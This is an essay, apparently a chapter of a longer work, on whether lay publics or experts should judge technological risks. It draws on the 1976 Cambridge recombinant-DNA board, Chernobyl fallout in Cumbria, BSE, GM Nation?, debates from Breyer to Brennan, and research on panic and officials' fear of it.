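In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. Some Harvard biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, an old enemy of the university, warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. The city council held two hearings before overflow crowds. At the second, on July 7, it voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and created a board to review them, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

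James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose the members. In his letter to the council, he explained why he had rejected the two obvious approaches (City of Cambridge, 1976). If he appointed supporters and opponents, they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. A board of scientists would be hard to fill fairly because most who knew the subject had already taken sides. He chose residents "from different walks of life," including a structural engineer, a nun who served at a hospital, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor and a former mayor.

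The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit* reported that Sullivan first named nine people and gave them two months. The board that issued the final report had eight members, although Cambridge Day counts seven. It met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. None had done biological research, but they could hire scientific consultants, inspect laboratory plans and ask the universities' safety committees for reports. Their report was unanimous, and a City of Cambridge council record dates it to January 5, 1977.

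The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH's guidelines with some extra precautions. The most important was that every P3 experiment should use an especially weakened strain of *E. coli*, known as EK-2. The board took this idea from a University of Michigan study. Daniel Hayes, the board's chairman, told Dalton in *DNA, Eventually* that some experiments might later move down from P4 to P3 laboratories, and that using the weaker strain was an added precaution that gave researchers little trouble. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, had only one reservation, which was that the precautions were strict enough for P4 work. Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board for educating itself and for its "sober judgement."

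The council passed an ordinance in February with standards that Time's *Doomsday* called only slightly stricter than the NIH's. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city also required laboratories to train workers in safety and include technicians' representatives on their safety committees. The technicians were the people most exposed if something went wrong, and the NIH had not required this.

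This is good evidence that lay people can judge a technical dispute, though it comes from a single board. Sullivan picked the members, and several knew something about medicine. They compared the experts' arguments rather than estimating the hazards themselves, and noticed that a cheap precaution was available. *The Biology Business* recounts that the NIH relaxed most of its guidelines in January 1980, so the board may have been too cautious, but if so, many of the experts were too.

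Unlike ordinary voters, the board also had four months, a specific question and the right to demand answers. A voter who read about the dispute only casually would have been as badly placed to judge it as Lippmann said. Cambridge shows that a few outsiders can become competent enough to advise on a decision if somebody gives them the time and access.

### The sheep that stayed radioactive

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. A week later, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northwest England. British ministers first said the fallout posed no risk to health. On June 20 the government banned farmers in parts of Cumbria and north Wales from moving or slaughtering sheep, and said the ban would last three weeks. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, a member complained the same day that newspapers had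 reported hot spots of caesium three weeks earlier.

The forecast had a reasonable scientific basis. A lamb excretes caesium quickly, so the concentration in its body halves about every 12 days if it eats clean grass. After three weeks about 30 percent would remain, and a lamb that started at three times the legal limit would be fit to sell. The scientists expected the grass to become clean because the soil would trap the caesium before new grass could take it up.

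Scientists had studied caesium in the clay soils of lowland farms, which hold it where roots can't easily absorb it. The acidic, peaty soil of the Cumbrian hills left much of it free for the roots to take up. The lambs ate the grass, excreted some of the caesium back onto the ground, and ate it again. On July 3 the government announced that it would free more than 1,200 Cumbrian holdings and restrict the others for three more weeks while it waited for "the expected fall" in caesium (Hansard, 1986). Three weeks later it made the remaining ban indefinite.

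In April 1987 Michael Jopling, the agriculture minister, told Parliament that the hill soils were not binding caesium as well as lowland soils did (Hansard 1987). In February 1988 the government said its officials had been "careful not to make premature predictions" (Hansard 1988), although the ban was originally supposed to last three weeks. The last restrictions ended on June 1, 2012, 26 years after the ban began (Food Standards Agency, *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*).

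Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, interviewed the farmers and published his best-known account of them, *Misunderstood Misunderstanding*, in 1992. He found that officials repeatedly gave advice that hill farmers could not follow. They suggested holding the lambs in the valleys, where the grass was less contaminated. The farmers knew that the valleys had too little grass and that using it up in summer would leave them short later. One official proposed feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said a hill sheep would hardly look at.

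The scientists also ignored the farmers when designing an experiment. To test whether spreading bentonite, a clay that binds caesium, would keep the caesium out of sheep, they fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hillsides would lose condition if penned in, which would spoil the comparison. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

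The farmers did not know the soil chemistry either, though people sometimes tell this story as if they had been right about the caesium. They knew about sheep, grass and the farming year, and the officials needed that knowledge to give useful advice. Wynne's study has become a central example in later arguments about who counts as an expert. It supports Dewey's point about the shoe, but it does not give farmers special authority on how caesium behaves in peat.

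The farmers also suspected that some of the radioactivity came from Sellafield, a nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials told them that the mixture of two forms of caesium showed it was fallout from Chernobyl. According to Wynne, scientists later attributed only about half of it to Chernobyl, and the rest to sources that included old weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had no measurements of their own, but they remembered how secretive officials had been about the fire, and the same officials had recently made a confident forecast that proved wrong within weeks. Their distrust was a sensible reason to ask for better evidence, though it did not prove that the caesium came from Sellafield.

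### BSE and the fear of a scare

Later in 1986, government vets identified a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. It spread through feed that contained the remains of other cattle. No one knew whether people could catch it from beef. The main reason for optimism was that sheep had suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, for some 200 years with no sign that it harmed people who ate them.

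The government set up an inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, which reported in October 2000 on who had known what. In its account, what advisers believed is fairly easy to separate from what the public heard.

In February 1989 a committee under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, advised the government that the risk to people from BSE appeared remote. The committee added that if it was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious." Ministers and officials cited its report for years. The Phillips inquiry found that they had treated a provisional opinion as a scientific certainty and lost sight of the warning.

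In May 1990 news broke that a cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested BSE might infect species that scrapie did not. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger on camera, and the Chief Medical Officer said everyone could eat British beef safely. On March 20, 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people, all under 42, had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. The government's scientific advisers thought exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. By the time the inquiry reported, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying. The British total eventually reached 178.

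The inquiry concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE." Ministers and officials gave false reassurance largely in good faith, because they believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry found "a consuming fear of provoking an irrational public scare" among scientific advisers and medical officials as well as politicians. It also found some secrecy in the first half of 1987, when managers in the veterinary service restricted what their staff could tell others about the disease.

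The reassurance also weakened the government's own precautions. In November 1989 the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. The ban was probably the most important thing it did to protect people, but ministers played it down to avoid worrying them. Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors heard the same reassurance, and the inquiry found that the widespread belief that BSE was no threat to people had affected how rigorously they applied the rules.

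Beef sales collapsed in 1996 and the European Union banned exports of British beef, but this is weak evidence that ministers had been right to fear a scare. People were reacting to the news that a fatal disease had probably reached them through their food, after years of hearing that it could not. They might have reacted differently in 1989 to an honest statement that the risk was probably small, that nobody could be sure, and that the offal ban therefore mattered. Researchers who study disasters have found that panic is rarer than officials expect, and the inquiry concluded that "the public should be trusted to respond rationally to openness."

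Bill Durodié, a British writer on risk and security, objected to the role of victims' relatives in the inquiry. He argued in a 2002 talk, *Eroding expertise*, that losing a relative gives nobody insight into the nature of a disease or how to treat it. He was right about the biology of BSE, but the inquiry was also examining how officials had behaved and what they had told people. The families could tell the inquiry, better than any veterinary scientist, which assurances they had believed and how hospitals had cared for their dying children.

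### What was wrong with the deficit model

In 1985 a Royal Society committee under the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who had been at Asilomar, urged scientists to do much more to explain their work to the public. The aim was worthy, but many scientists drew from it what critics later called the deficit model, the belief that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge and that more information will win them over.

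Each of these cases contradicts the deficit model in a different way. In Cambridge a Nobel laureate in biology led the opposition, and the residents' board added precautions after four months of study. In Cumbria the officials themselves did not know how hill soils held caesium or how farmers kept sheep. With BSE, people who accepted the official information ended up less accurately informed than people who distrusted it, so repeating that information would have made matters worse.

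The model is sometimes right. People do hold mistaken beliefs about risks, as the studies of causes of death found, and accurate information can correct them. In the same talk, Durodié complained that parents of autistic children were advising the public on the safety of the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The fear that the vaccine caused autism was unfounded, and parents who acted on it left their children exposed to measles. The mistake is to assume that any disagreement comes from ignorance before finding out what the other side knows and whether the dispute is about facts.

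By 2000 much of the British establishment had accepted some version of this criticism. That year the House of Lords report *Science and Society* recommended dialogue with the public, and in March 2002 the Royal Society held a national forum to encourage it. The largest test of this dialogue came in 2003.

### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, called GM Nation?, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. An independent board ran it for about six weeks. There were more than 600 public meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of them said they never wanted to see the crops grown in Britain.

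Anyone could attend the meetings, so they attracted people who already cared about the issue, including campaigners. The organizers had expected this and also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in it. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks finding out more, and met again. They began with less firm views than people at the open meetings. As they learned more, they saw more possible benefits in medicine and for poor countries, but on the whole became more doubtful about growing the crops.

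This counted against the deficit model, which predicts that information will reassure people, and against the view that campaigners had invented the public's unease. But we can't infer from the groups how many people in Britain shared that unease. Even if the organizers had picked the 77 at random, an even split among them would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. No comparison group met twice without the information, so the discussion itself may have hardened people's views. Academics who evaluated the debate surveyed a much larger sample and found more ambivalence. They concluded that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings suggested.

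The year before, Durodié had made a familiar complaint about such exercises, calling public dialogue about science "the conceit of a minority" who claimed to speak for everyone else. He feared that it would marginalize real experts. His description fits the open meetings of GM Nation? fairly well, since a head count there mostly measured who chose to attend. It applies less well to the recruited groups and to the Cambridge board, whose members had no campaign to advance and reached a conclusion that their mayor disliked.

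He also argued that consultation can "deflect blame from those with a real responsibility to be accountable," a point that supporters of dialogue should take more seriously. In Cambridge the board advised, but elected councillors had to vote on its report in public. The British government had promised to consider and respond to the findings of GM Nation?, but not to follow them. In March 2004 it approved one variety of modified maize in principle, with conditions, and said it would judge other crops case by case. Ministers had evidence from a scientific review and field trials as well as the debate, so the people who filled in the 37,000 questionnaires could not tell whether their answers had made any difference.

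## Arguments for and against leaving risk decisions to experts, 1993–2017

Durodié's fear that public dialogue would push experts aside followed a decade of argument in the United States over whether the public already had too much influence on risk policy. Some legal scholars thought public alarm made the government spend heavily on trivial dangers while larger ones continued to kill people. If they were right, more people may die when the government does what voters ask.

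### Public alarm and the cost of saving a life

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, argued for leaving risk decisions to experts in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). One of his examples was a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. According to Zubler's (1994) review of the book, an extra $9.3 million of cleanup raised the number of days a year that a child could eat dirt there without harm from 70 to 245. The site was a swamp where no children ate dirt, and more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000 anyway.

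Breyer also compared how much different rules cost per life saved. A rule on fires in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life, and one on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. At $100,000 per life, $4.2 billion would save 42,000 people. Some rules did more harm than good. Sewage regulations meant to save one life every five years would have encouraged cities to burn the waste, causing two cancer deaths a year, or ten for each life saved.

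He blamed a vicious circle in which people misjudge risks and Congress responds to their fears with strict laws. Regulators then have to fill gaps in the science with assumptions that look arbitrary, so people trust the regulators less and demand even stricter laws. In 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency's science advisers found that the public worried a lot about industrial pollution of waterways and little about radon, an invisible radioactive gas, while the agency's experts ranked the two risks the other way round.

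Breyer's argument can be set out like this:

1. Money and attention for safety are limited, so spending them on tiny risks leaves larger ones in place.
2. The public often misjudges which risks are larger, and better explanations are unlikely to change this.
3. Politicians respond to public alarm, and regulators respond to politicians.
4. Experts with some protection from politics could compare risks across the whole government and put the effort where it saves the most lives.
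5. The government should therefore give such experts the authority to set priorities.

Stephen Breyer proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants who had worked in several agencies. He argued that this would help democracy, because Congress and the public could follow a few clear policy choices more easily than many scattered ones. Joseph Biden, who chaired Breyer's confirmation hearings, called him "presumptuous and elitist."

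The first premise is weaker than it looks, because money saved on one risk doesn't automatically go to another. A company that spends less on waste disposal won't spend the savings on aircraft safety. The figures also contain value judgments. Breyer's table included a rule that supposedly cost $5.7 trillion per life saved, according to another review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling argued in 1998 that the most extreme figures in such tables were due in large part to discounting, which counts a death prevented in the future as less than one prevented now. At 10 percent a year, preventing a death 30 years from now counts as preventing about one-seventeenth of a death today, so a rule that prevents it appears to cost about 17 times as much per life. Economists can't settle by calculation how much a future death should matter.

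Zubler accepted Breyer's economics but thought he underestimated ordinary people, because studies had found that workers judged the dangers of their jobs fairly accurately. A more critical reviewer of *Breaking the Vicious Circle* objected that some of the policies Breyer called problems reflected other values, and that the public might be right where the science was uncertain. Breyer's case is strongest where a policy defeats its own purpose. Neither objection accounts for the sewage rule, for example, which failed even by the standard of people who care only about preventing cancer.

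### Values and blunders

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein shared Breyer's worry and gave a fuller account of how public alarm grows. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) described a chain reaction in which someone voices a fear and others repeat it, partly because they take what they hear as evidence and partly to protect their reputations. The fear seems more plausible as more people repeat it. A thousand worried letters to a congressman may therefore be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments.

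In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein wrote that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders." His argument runs as follows:

1. A democratic government should respect what people care about, but it need not act on their factual mistakes.
2. Public demands for regulation often rest on such mistakes, because people judge risks by mental shortcuts and strong feelings.
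3. Cost-benefit analysis combines the best estimates of risk with the value that people themselves put on safety.
4. Where public demands conflict with a sound cost-benefit analysis, officials should generally follow the analysis.

Analysts often estimate the value of safety from wages. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $600 in yearly pay. Ten thousand such workers receive an extra $6 million in total, and on average one more of them dies each year, so the analysts value preventing a death at $6 million. The chemical plant is expected to cause 0.1 deaths a year, so by this method making it perfectly safe would be worth up to $600,000 a year.

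But the people downwind, unlike the workers, took neither the job nor the money. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, doubt that people's labor-market choices show what they want elsewhere. When analysts use surveys instead, some people refuse to name a price, or name an absurd one, because they object to pricing the thing at all. Analysts usually discard these answers, so a resident who thinks the company has no business buying her consent would drop out of a calculation that is supposed to represent her values.

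In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues attacked the second premise. They argued that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society, which they called cultural cognition. People who favor free markets and respect established authority tend to think industry is safe, since a dangerous industry would need regulation and its leaders would look incompetent. People who see industry as a source of inequality tend to think it is dangerous. An expert who dismisses these fears as irrational may therefore also be dismissing a view of how people should live.

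According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), this dispute led to an experiment that tested whether better reasoning would lead people to agree. Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed people invented results from a trial of a skin cream. In a similar task, 200 of 300 patients who used the cream got better, as did 80 of 100 who did not. The cream seems to work if one looks only at the 200, but 67 percent of its users improved, compared with 80 percent of non-users. Fewer than half of the participants interpreted the results correctly, and people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics.

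Kahan's team then used the same kind of table to present a study of gun control and crime. When the correct answer was that gun control had reduced crime, liberals often found it, especially those who were good with numbers. Conservatives rarely did, and skill with numbers didn't help them. When the correct answer was that crime had increased, the pattern reversed. People apparently used their skill to check an answer only when they disliked it.

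This is a serious problem for the hope that people would agree with the experts if they thought harder. But it doesn't apply to every risk. Christiansen and Hallsson note that Americans are not culturally divided over artificial sweeteners or cellphone radiation, and that people who know more science agree with scientists more often on such subjects. In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, the limits on how people think, rather than an alternative to it.

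The experiment also doesn't show that governments should act on false beliefs. Misreading a table about crime is still a mistake, however deeply it expresses the reader's values. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) insisted that democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's views of risk. But they conceded that they had "overstated" their position if they seemed to want to respect every such view, "no matter how empirically misguided." Kahan and colleagues had even suggested that dry expert analysis might stop groups from using the law to declare their way of life superior, a better defense of Sunstein's program than his own.

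### Whether knowing better gives anyone the right to rule

Breyer and Sunstein wanted elected governments to delegate decisions to experts, and a government can take back what it delegates. The philosopher Jason Brennan went further in *Against Democracy* (2016), which defends epistocracy. He compared an electorate to a jury. If jurors convicted a man after ignoring the evidence, nobody should enforce their verdict, and he thought the same standard should apply to voters:

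1. Political decisions can take away people's money, freedom and lives, and people cannot easily opt out of them.
2. People have a right that anyone who makes such decisions for them do so competently and in good faith.
3. Electorates often decide incompetently, because a single vote almost never changes the result and voters have little reason to inform themselves.
4. If some form of epistocracy would decide more competently, we should replace democracy with it.

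The forms he considered included extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge and a council of knowledgeable citizens that could veto laws. He admitted that nobody yet knew how well these would work.

David Estlund, another philosopher, had already answered an argument of this kind in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepted that some people know better than others what a government should do. His reply to such a person was, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a stranger should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet. Estlund thought that political power needs a justification no reasonable person could reject, and that reasonable people will always disagree about who is wise. He also worried that a test that selects educated people could select for the prejudices they share.

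Brennan could also ask what gives a majority the right to rule, since this isn't obvious when 51 percent of a town vote to put the chemical plant beside the other 49 percent. Estlund answered that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that a neighbor's judgment is superior, and that democracy also has to make reasonably good decisions. That seems enough to reject extra votes for people who pass a test, but it doesn't rule out Breyer's civil servants, whose authority would come from Congress rather than from their own wisdom.

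Brennan's proposals also fit technical risks poorly. A voter could pass a test on economics and the constitution without knowing anything about valves, and an engineer could fail it. Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, argues that both sides of this debate compare democracy with an imaginary regime of pure expert rule. Real democracies already use experts constantly, and he thinks scholars should ask how to organize the experts' work.

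### A thousand voters and five experts

Estlund's reply leaves open whether experts would decide better. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large, varied groups can be wiser than a few able people. She drew on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which the best problem solvers tend to think alike and get stuck at the same point, while a more varied group finds a way past it. The result holds only under certain conditions, such as everyone having some ability at the problem and being able to recognize a better answer when somebody suggests it. Residents can recognize a better evacuation route, but most could not tell which of two valve designs is safer.

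Landemore also used the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If the voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

If 1,001 voters are each right 51 percent of the time, on average about 510.5 of them will vote correctly, and a majority requires 501. The number of correct votes varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 16, so the average is about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the majority threshold. The majority is therefore right about 74 percent of the time. With 10,001 such voters, it would be right about 98 percent of the time. A single expert who is right 90 percent of the time would be as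 reliable as a majority vote of about 4,100 such voters.

The theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 1,001 voters is right 49 percent of the time, the majority is right about 26 percent of the time, and a larger electorate would do worse. The studies of causes of death found that people's errors mostly ran in the same direction, so the public's accuracy can easily fall below half on particular questions.

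Voters also rarely judge independently. Suppose the 1,001 voters belong to 11 groups of 91, and everyone in each group copies that group's own commentator, who is right 51 percent of the time. Each voter is as reliable as before, but the vote now reflects only 11 independent judgments, and the majority is right only about 53 percent of the time. A cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein described has the same effect.

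Panels of experts have this problem too. If five engineers are each right 90 percent of the time and judge independently, their majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Suppose instead that they all use the same computer model, which gives all five the wrong answer on 8 percent of questions. If they make few other mistakes, so that each is still right 90 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 8 percent of the time, roughly nine times as often. As with the two reactor pumps, a shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of having more than one. When such a panel unanimously calls a plant safe, its verdict may therefore be little stronger evidence than one engineer's opinion.

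The theorem applies only to questions with a right answer. A vote of 10,001 people might help estimate how many of them could leave town in an hour. It can also settle whether they will accept the plant, but it then has authority because they would bear the risk. Landemore compared democracy with rule by a few "when both are equipped with a competent technocracy," as Moore points out, and did not propose to replace engineers with voters.

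### Whose experience counts

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked who should join technical discussions. Scholars of science had shown that people without scientific credentials sometimes know things that scientists need. Collins and Evans agreed, but worried that their colleagues no longer had a principled reason to keep anyone out. They proposed limiting technical judgments to people with relevant expertise, whether or not they have credentials.

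They distinguished two useful kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, as a reactor engineer can design a cooling system, while people with interactional expertise can only discuss the work competently with those who do it. Even interactional expertise is hard to acquire. Moore mentions that Collins struggled to pass for a gravitational-wave physicist in conversation.

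Collins and Evans argued that the Cumbrian farmers belonged in the technical discussion because they had contributory expertise about sheep. They disliked the phrase "lay expertise" because people who know this much about a subject are not lay people in it. By their reasoning, a London journalist with strong views on radiation would have had no special claim to join the technical discussion, though she would have had the same rights as anyone else in the political one.

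Two leading scholars of science and politics, Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne, whose study of the farmers Collins and Evans had used, objected to their argument in 2003. Wynne argued that Collins and Evans assumed everyone agreed on the question. Officials may ask how large a risk is when the public wants to know why anybody needs the technology and who will control it. Jasanoff argued that institutions and political cultures help determine what counts as relevant expertise. She thought the public takes part in risk decisions to test how experts frame a problem and to hold them to account, as well as to supply missing facts.

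Holst and Molander's *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise* works through the example of regulating a toxic chemical. Somebody must decide whether to count only the total harm or also who suffers it, which measures of health to use, and how much environmental damage to accept for economic reasons. Scientists must also decide how many studies are enough to call the chemical harmful, which depends on whether it is worse to risk exposing more people to a poison while waiting for evidence or to risk banning something harmless.

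Holst and Molander nevertheless think that facts and values can usually be separated well enough. Once people have chosen what to measure, measuring it is mostly a technical job. This seems right, and it leaves Collins and Evans with a workable rule for answering questions. But Collins and Evans need a separate rule for choosing the questions, and Wynne and Jasanoff were right that experts without instructions will choose the questions by default. Engineers asked only whether the chemical plant meets the industry's standard could answer correctly even if no one had considered a safer site.

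Governments sometimes present such choices as purely technical. In 1962 President Kennedy said that most problems the country faced were technical or administrative and involved questions "beyond the comprehension of most men." *The Technocrat's Dilemma* (2022), an essay by Alexander Stern in The New Atlantis, argues that this approach lets people only accept or reject what experts tell them, and so encourages both blind faith and blanket distrust. Stern gives examples of this but doesn't test the claim. But if officials say that science dictated a decision when it didn't, people who dislike the decision have a reason to doubt the science.

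### Holding experts to account

Holst and Molander start from the fact that modern governments cannot do without experts. An outsider usually can't check an expert's reasoning, but she can consider how well the expert answers critics, whether other experts agree, how good the expert's past judgments were, and what the expert stands to gain. Each of these can mislead her. Agreement, for instance, is weak evidence if the other experts have just taken a colleague's word, just as the five engineers with one computer model were little better than one engineer.

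They therefore want institutions to do much of the checking, and they sort the possible mechanisms into three groups:

| What the mechanism targets | Examples | What it would mean at the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' behavior | Rules on evidence and conflicts of interest; reviews of past performance; no new appointments after bad work | The engineers publish the data behind the 1 in 10,000, and nobody with shares in the company judges it |
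| Experts' judgments | Review by peers, other disciplines, officials, legislators and the public | Doctors question the estimate of 1,000 deaths, and the engineers must state what they don't know |
| The conditions of their work | Teams instead of single authors; members from different fields and schools of thought | The panel includes someone who doubts the company's model |

Several of these measures would have helped in earlier cases. Rasmussen's team would have had to state its uncertainty more honestly, and NASA's senior officials might have heard from Thiokol's engineers. The European Commission already had written rules of this kind, including that experts should identify their evidence and explain any remaining disagreement. Holst and Molander note that the Commission may not fully follow its rules and had not decided whether or how to punish experts for sloppy work.

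More openness can make experts' work worse as well as better. People may judge an argument less carefully when they know it comes from an expert, and experts may speak less frankly in public. Including ordinary citizens can expose mistakes, but it can also take up time with plainly wrong claims. Holst and Molander accept some of these drawbacks for the sake of respect and inclusion, although they think the main reason to use experts is to improve decisions.

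Moore focuses more on who questions the experts, and describes three arrangements. In the first, citizens tell elected representatives what is troubling them, or where the shoe pinches, in Dewey's phrase, and the representatives question the experts. Voters have little to do under this arrangement, but legislators have a lot to do and need their own researchers. The AEC's overseers in Congress could question the agency, but they shared its hopes for nuclear power.

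In Moore's second arrangement, a group of ordinary citizens hears from experts and reaches a judgment, much as the Cambridge board did. Such groups can advise other voters. In the American Citizens' Initiative Review, for example, randomly chosen citizens examine competing claims about a ballot measure and write a balanced summary of the evidence. Critics say these groups can become a way to bypass public debate, since most people never take part.

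The third relies on associations that recruit or develop their own experts. AIDS activists in the United States learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. They also had power because researchers needed patients for the trials, and the activists could threaten not to cooperate. People downwind of a chemical plant rarely have anything comparable to withhold, so they may hire an engineer, improve their argument and still be ignored.

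Moore recognizes that these arrangements can work against each other. An association that challenges official experts may expose a hidden assumption, but it may also spread doubt about a sound conclusion, as some industries have done deliberately. Experts who fear this are tempted to hide their disagreements. Economists, for example, have privately admitted reservations about trade policy that they would not voice in public. Moore doesn't think this problem can be fully solved, because people have good reason to trust experts only if somebody is free to challenge them.

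### Which preferences policy should follow

Even well-supervised experts need to know what the public wants, and public demands often reflect both values and factual mistakes. Christiansen and Hallsson suggest that governments should ideally follow the preferences people would have if they had the facts right.

A resident might want a chemical plant closed because she believes it has a 1 in 100 chance of exploding each year, when the best estimate is 1 in 10,000. If she believed the best estimate, she might accept the plant, accept it only with a new evacuation road, or still want it closed. Officials may be confident that she is wrong about the chance but not know which of these she would choose. If they do what she asks now, they may be acting on a mistake, but if they ignore her, they may override her values. Christiansen and Hallsson call this the responsiveness dilemma, and they doubt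 that cost-benefit analysis solves it.

The dilemma is worse where the science is uncertain. If the evidence supports any figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, officials cannot choose which one to plan for on expertise alone. Christiansen and Hallsson think the public's views may have a legitimate role in that choice. They exclude beliefs that contradict established science, even when those beliefs express a worldview.

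They are also suspicious of preferences that would survive any change in the facts. They argue that someone who still wanted to restrict a factory's emissions after accepting that they were harmless could only be acting on a general hostility to industry. Someone who opposed any limits after accepting that the emissions were deadly would be showing disregard for the victims. The second point is hard to dispute, but the first is too hasty when the danger is small rather than zero, because a resident may fully accept the 1 in 10,000 figure and still object that nobody asked her.

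They advise bringing people with opposing views together to discuss the evidence, since some experiments have found that this moves them closer on the facts. It also helps if the facts don't seem to threaten anyone's values. In one study, people who favored free markets took evidence of climate change more seriously after reading that engineering the climate might be part of the answer. Officials could misuse this finding by choosing whichever framing wins consent. In a discussion with engineers, by contrast, residents can answer back and say what they would want once they had accepted the estimate.

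## Fear of panic and the effects of telling the public, 2001–2023

Residents can discuss a risk only if somebody tells them about it. Officials often hesitate to do so because they expect frightened people to panic. British ministers and their advisers gave false reassurance about BSE for this reason. Since the 1950s, researchers have been testing whether frightened people do panic.

### How often people panic

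Disaster researchers usually use "panic" more narrowly than the public does, to mean fear that drives people to reckless acts that put them or others in greater danger. In *Panic*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) reviewed nearly 50 years of research and concluded that people rarely behave this way, even when they are terrified. E. L. Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had found only "a very few marginal instances" of panic.

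In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the cabaret room when staff told them to leave, and most of them lined up calmly at two side exits. Some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables once smoke and flames came in, but they did not attack the people in front of them. Clarke thinks more would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner. Delaying the alarm to keep the crowd calm would have made things worse.

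Survivors often say there was panic, but then usually describe orderly behavior. After an airliner crashed and burned at Little Rock in 1999, one passenger said that "panic set in." He then said that he and several other men had tried to widen a hole in the fuselage, and that he had let at least six people out before him. Blaming panic can also hide somebody else's mistake. About 130 people died in what the press called a soccer stampede in Ghana in 2001, after police fired tear gas into a crowd of 30,000 in a stadium with locked exits.

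Clarke acknowledges that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so he can't say how often panic occurs, and in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (Clarke, 2003) he claims only that it is quite rare "at least in the United States." The strict definition of panic leaves out some behavior that officials have good reason to fear. If depositors hear that a bank is short of cash, each of them may sensibly withdraw her savings before the others do, and together they will ruin the bank even though none of them has lost control. Officials therefore have better reason to worry about a run on scarce supplies than about a crowd losing control.

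### Officials' fear of the public's fear

Clarke and Chess (2008) argued in *Elites and Panic* that elites may fear public panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. Their examples included the anthrax attacks of 2001, and they called the argument "evocative, not definitive." Officials' fear that the public will panic, and the harmful choices this fear leads them to make, are usually called elite panic. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the mayor took about 1,500 police officers off search and rescue to deal with looters, while people were still waiting on their roofs. Many reports of violence in the city turned out to be false or exaggerated.

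A milder form is common in ordinary emergency planning. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Peter Sandman, who popularized the formula about hazard and outrage, advised governments on how to talk about terrorism and epidemics. He and Jody Lanard often showed officials a scale that ran from apathy through interest, concern and fear to terror, and then to panic or denial. *Fear of Fear* (Sandman and Lanard 2003) reports that when they asked officials where on the scale the public should be, the officials always chose "concern." When the pair argued for "fear," the officials usually suggested adding "high concern" to the scale.

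According to Sandman and Lanard, these officials wanted people to prepare for a frightening event without being frightened, which is impossible. They also described "panic panic," in which officials think the public is panicking when people are only taking precautions. They said officials make this mistake because they expect criticism for alarming people, and often get it, and because their pride suffers when people take precautions they have called unnecessary. Officials may also be frightened themselves and attribute the feeling to the public.

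The last explanation is the hardest to check, and Sandman and Lanard support it mainly with emails from officials they had advised. The point about pride is more useful for recognizing contempt. A health official who sees people ignoring her advice can call them hysterical and so avoid asking why they didn't believe it.

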